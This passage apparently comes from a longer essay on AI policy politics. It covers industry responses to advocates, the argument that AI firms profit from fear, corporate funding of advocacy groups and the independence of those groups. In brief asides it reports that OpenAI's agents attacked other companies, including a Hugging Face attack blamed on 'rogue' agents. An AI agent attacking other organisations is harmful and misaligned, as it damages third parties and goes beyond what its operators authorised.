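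Firms can also leave public opposition to a trade group. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. He signed it. Any hostile headlines were about CCIA, and its members didn't need to comment.

Ignoring advocates stops working when somebody with authority needs an answer. OpenAI could ignore an open letter, but it had to respond to two attorneys general because it needed their consent. Ignoring advocates also stops working when they are employees who might leave, or when an accident makes a warning believable.

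Competitors can get a company to respond faster than any of these. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time on 12 September 2026. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz's timeline. Once two or three companies had answered, reporters could ask the rest why they hadn't, and within four days Zuckerberg, Huang and Nadella had all taken a position. PauseAI had been asking some of the same people to respond for more than three years.

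### The charge that AI firms profit from fear

Many critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it benefits them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this view. Sasha Luccioni studies the environmental effects of AI, and Travis LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University.

They begin with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which the press and the authorities exaggerate a threat and blame an unpopular group for it. The panic over AI, they argue, is the other way round. The people raising the alarm run the companies that sell the product, and the villain is an imaginary machine instead of a marginal group. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, this helps the companies in several ways:

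- A product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful, so the warning works as an advertisement.
- People who are arguing about extinction pay less attention to energy, water, surveillance and stolen work.
- Fear supports licences and costly safety procedures, which can favour established companies over small ones and free models.
- Decisions that belong to the public start to look like technical problems that only insiders can solve.

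On this view, protesters who treat AI as one unstoppable force strengthen the companies they oppose. Luccioni and LaCroix give the Hugging Face attack as an example. They say talk of "rogue" agents made a failure of OpenAI's security look like a quirk of its software.

Politicians on the right have made a similar accusation. Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and called it a bit of a Trojan horse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

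Sam Altman's Senate testimony gives mixed support to the claim that AI companies promote fear to win licensing rules that limit competition. In May 2023 he asked for a new agency to license powerful models, when few other companies could have built them. Two years later, under a president who disliked regulation, he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. A company that promoted fear to win a licensing system would be unlikely to argue against one before the Senate.

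Political spending is stronger evidence against the charge that large developers want fear to produce rules that keep out small competitors. If that were their aim, SB 1047 should have suited them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to it. OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz then supplied nearly all the money for Leading the Future's main committee, which worked for lighter rules. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, attributes that year's record lobbying to companies trying to halt tougher regulation and shape the rest. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support.

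Tech leaders haven't gained official influence by raising fears about AI either. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, have seats on a White House advisory council on AI. None of the four is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

The claim about market value is harder to test, since nobody can observe what investors would have paid for a company that kept quiet. The warnings also have a downside for the company, because telling everyone how dangerous its models are makes government intervention more likely. PYMNTS reports that in June 2026 the US government delayed the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Nvidia gains as much as anyone from excitement about AI, yet its chief executive plays the dangers down.

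The charge is also hard to apply to people who gain nothing from the warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky was warning about extinction long before any AI company was worth investing in. Companies may have amplified these arguments but did not originate them.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that people on every side use uncertainty about future AI to their advantage, including those who sign letters calling for a pause and investors who oppose regulation. This is probably true, but if alarm and reassurance both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing a company says could refute the argument.

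A narrower, more defensible charge is that once people are afraid, companies try to make the resulting rules resemble what they already do and to choose who checks them. OpenAI's terms for admitting its evaluators are a good example. Companies can do this even when the fear is justified and they did not create it.

### Whether firms should help a movement

People who think firms should support public advocacy start by pointing out that firms can know about dangers before the public does. OpenAI knew before the public did that its agents had attacked other companies. When a company has evidence of a danger to other people, keeping quiet is hard to defend. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company spent years casting doubt on it in public, and few people now think that was acceptable.

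They also point to the imbalance of money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in October 2026 that all the money was on the side of no regulation. He exaggerated, given Anthropic's $40 million, but without that money his claim would have been much closer to the truth. A movement that refuses all corporate help makes it easier for companies without such scruples to dominate the debate.

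The opposing view is that a company's help changes a movement, even unintentionally. The groups that beat SOPA with help from large websites could do little about the next bill after those websites changed their minds. Endorsements can also do harm. When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks could dismiss the idea as a trick by Anthropic, which would have been harder if the call had come from PauseAI. A company may also endorse a milder version of a demand, as Amodei did when he supported pacing but rejected a pause, and so make the original campaigners look unreasonable.

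The two sides disagree less when sharing information is considered separately from giving money. A company has a strong duty to tell the public what it knows, and doing so doesn't make anyone dependent on it. It could publish reports of incidents, let staff speak publicly and disclose which bills it supports. These steps don't oblige it to fund a campaign, and they would be more useful than funding one while withholding its evidence.

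### Who pays AI policy groups

Research on other industries suggests that the worry about money is justified. The economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared grants from large American companies' foundations with comments on proposed federal rules. After a nonprofit received a grant, it was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Regulators' explanations of the final rules were also closer to the company's view when its grantees had commented. Some companies may fund groups that already agree with them, but even then a regulator who assumed those groups were independent would be misled.

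Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This leaves legislators with fewer independent experts to choose from, though it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

Most groups worried about catastrophic risk depend on philanthropy. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that it was paying, through another nonprofit, for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this steered Congress towards distant dangers and towards rules that would suit the leading developers. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. His foundation had funded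 work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, so the investment wasn't the original reason for that funding, but groups that take its money can't call themselves entirely independent of the industry.

Foundations can also change what a movement asks for. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has shown that, in the 1920s, a foundation called the Garland Fund drew the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against lynching and towards education. The fund's directors sympathised with the NAACP but had different priorities, and their money gave them influence over its agenda.

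Some groups have rules to protect their independence. Greenpeace and Public Citizen accept no money from companies. METR takes no payment from AI developers for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits and could hardly do the work without them. Public First Action has no such rule. Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that the group not spend them on candidates, which limits how the group can use the money but doesn't make it less dependent on that money.

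A complete ban on corporate money is easy to explain to supporters, but PauseAI UK's fundraising suggests that few AI groups could replace a large donor with small ones. A cap on the share of a group's funding that any one donor can give would address the main danger, that the group can't afford to lose that donor. Anthropic's $40 million may have been as much as two fifths of what Public First Action had raised by the end of July 2026. If Public First Action wants a rule that Anthropic opposes, it will have to decide whether it can manage without that money.
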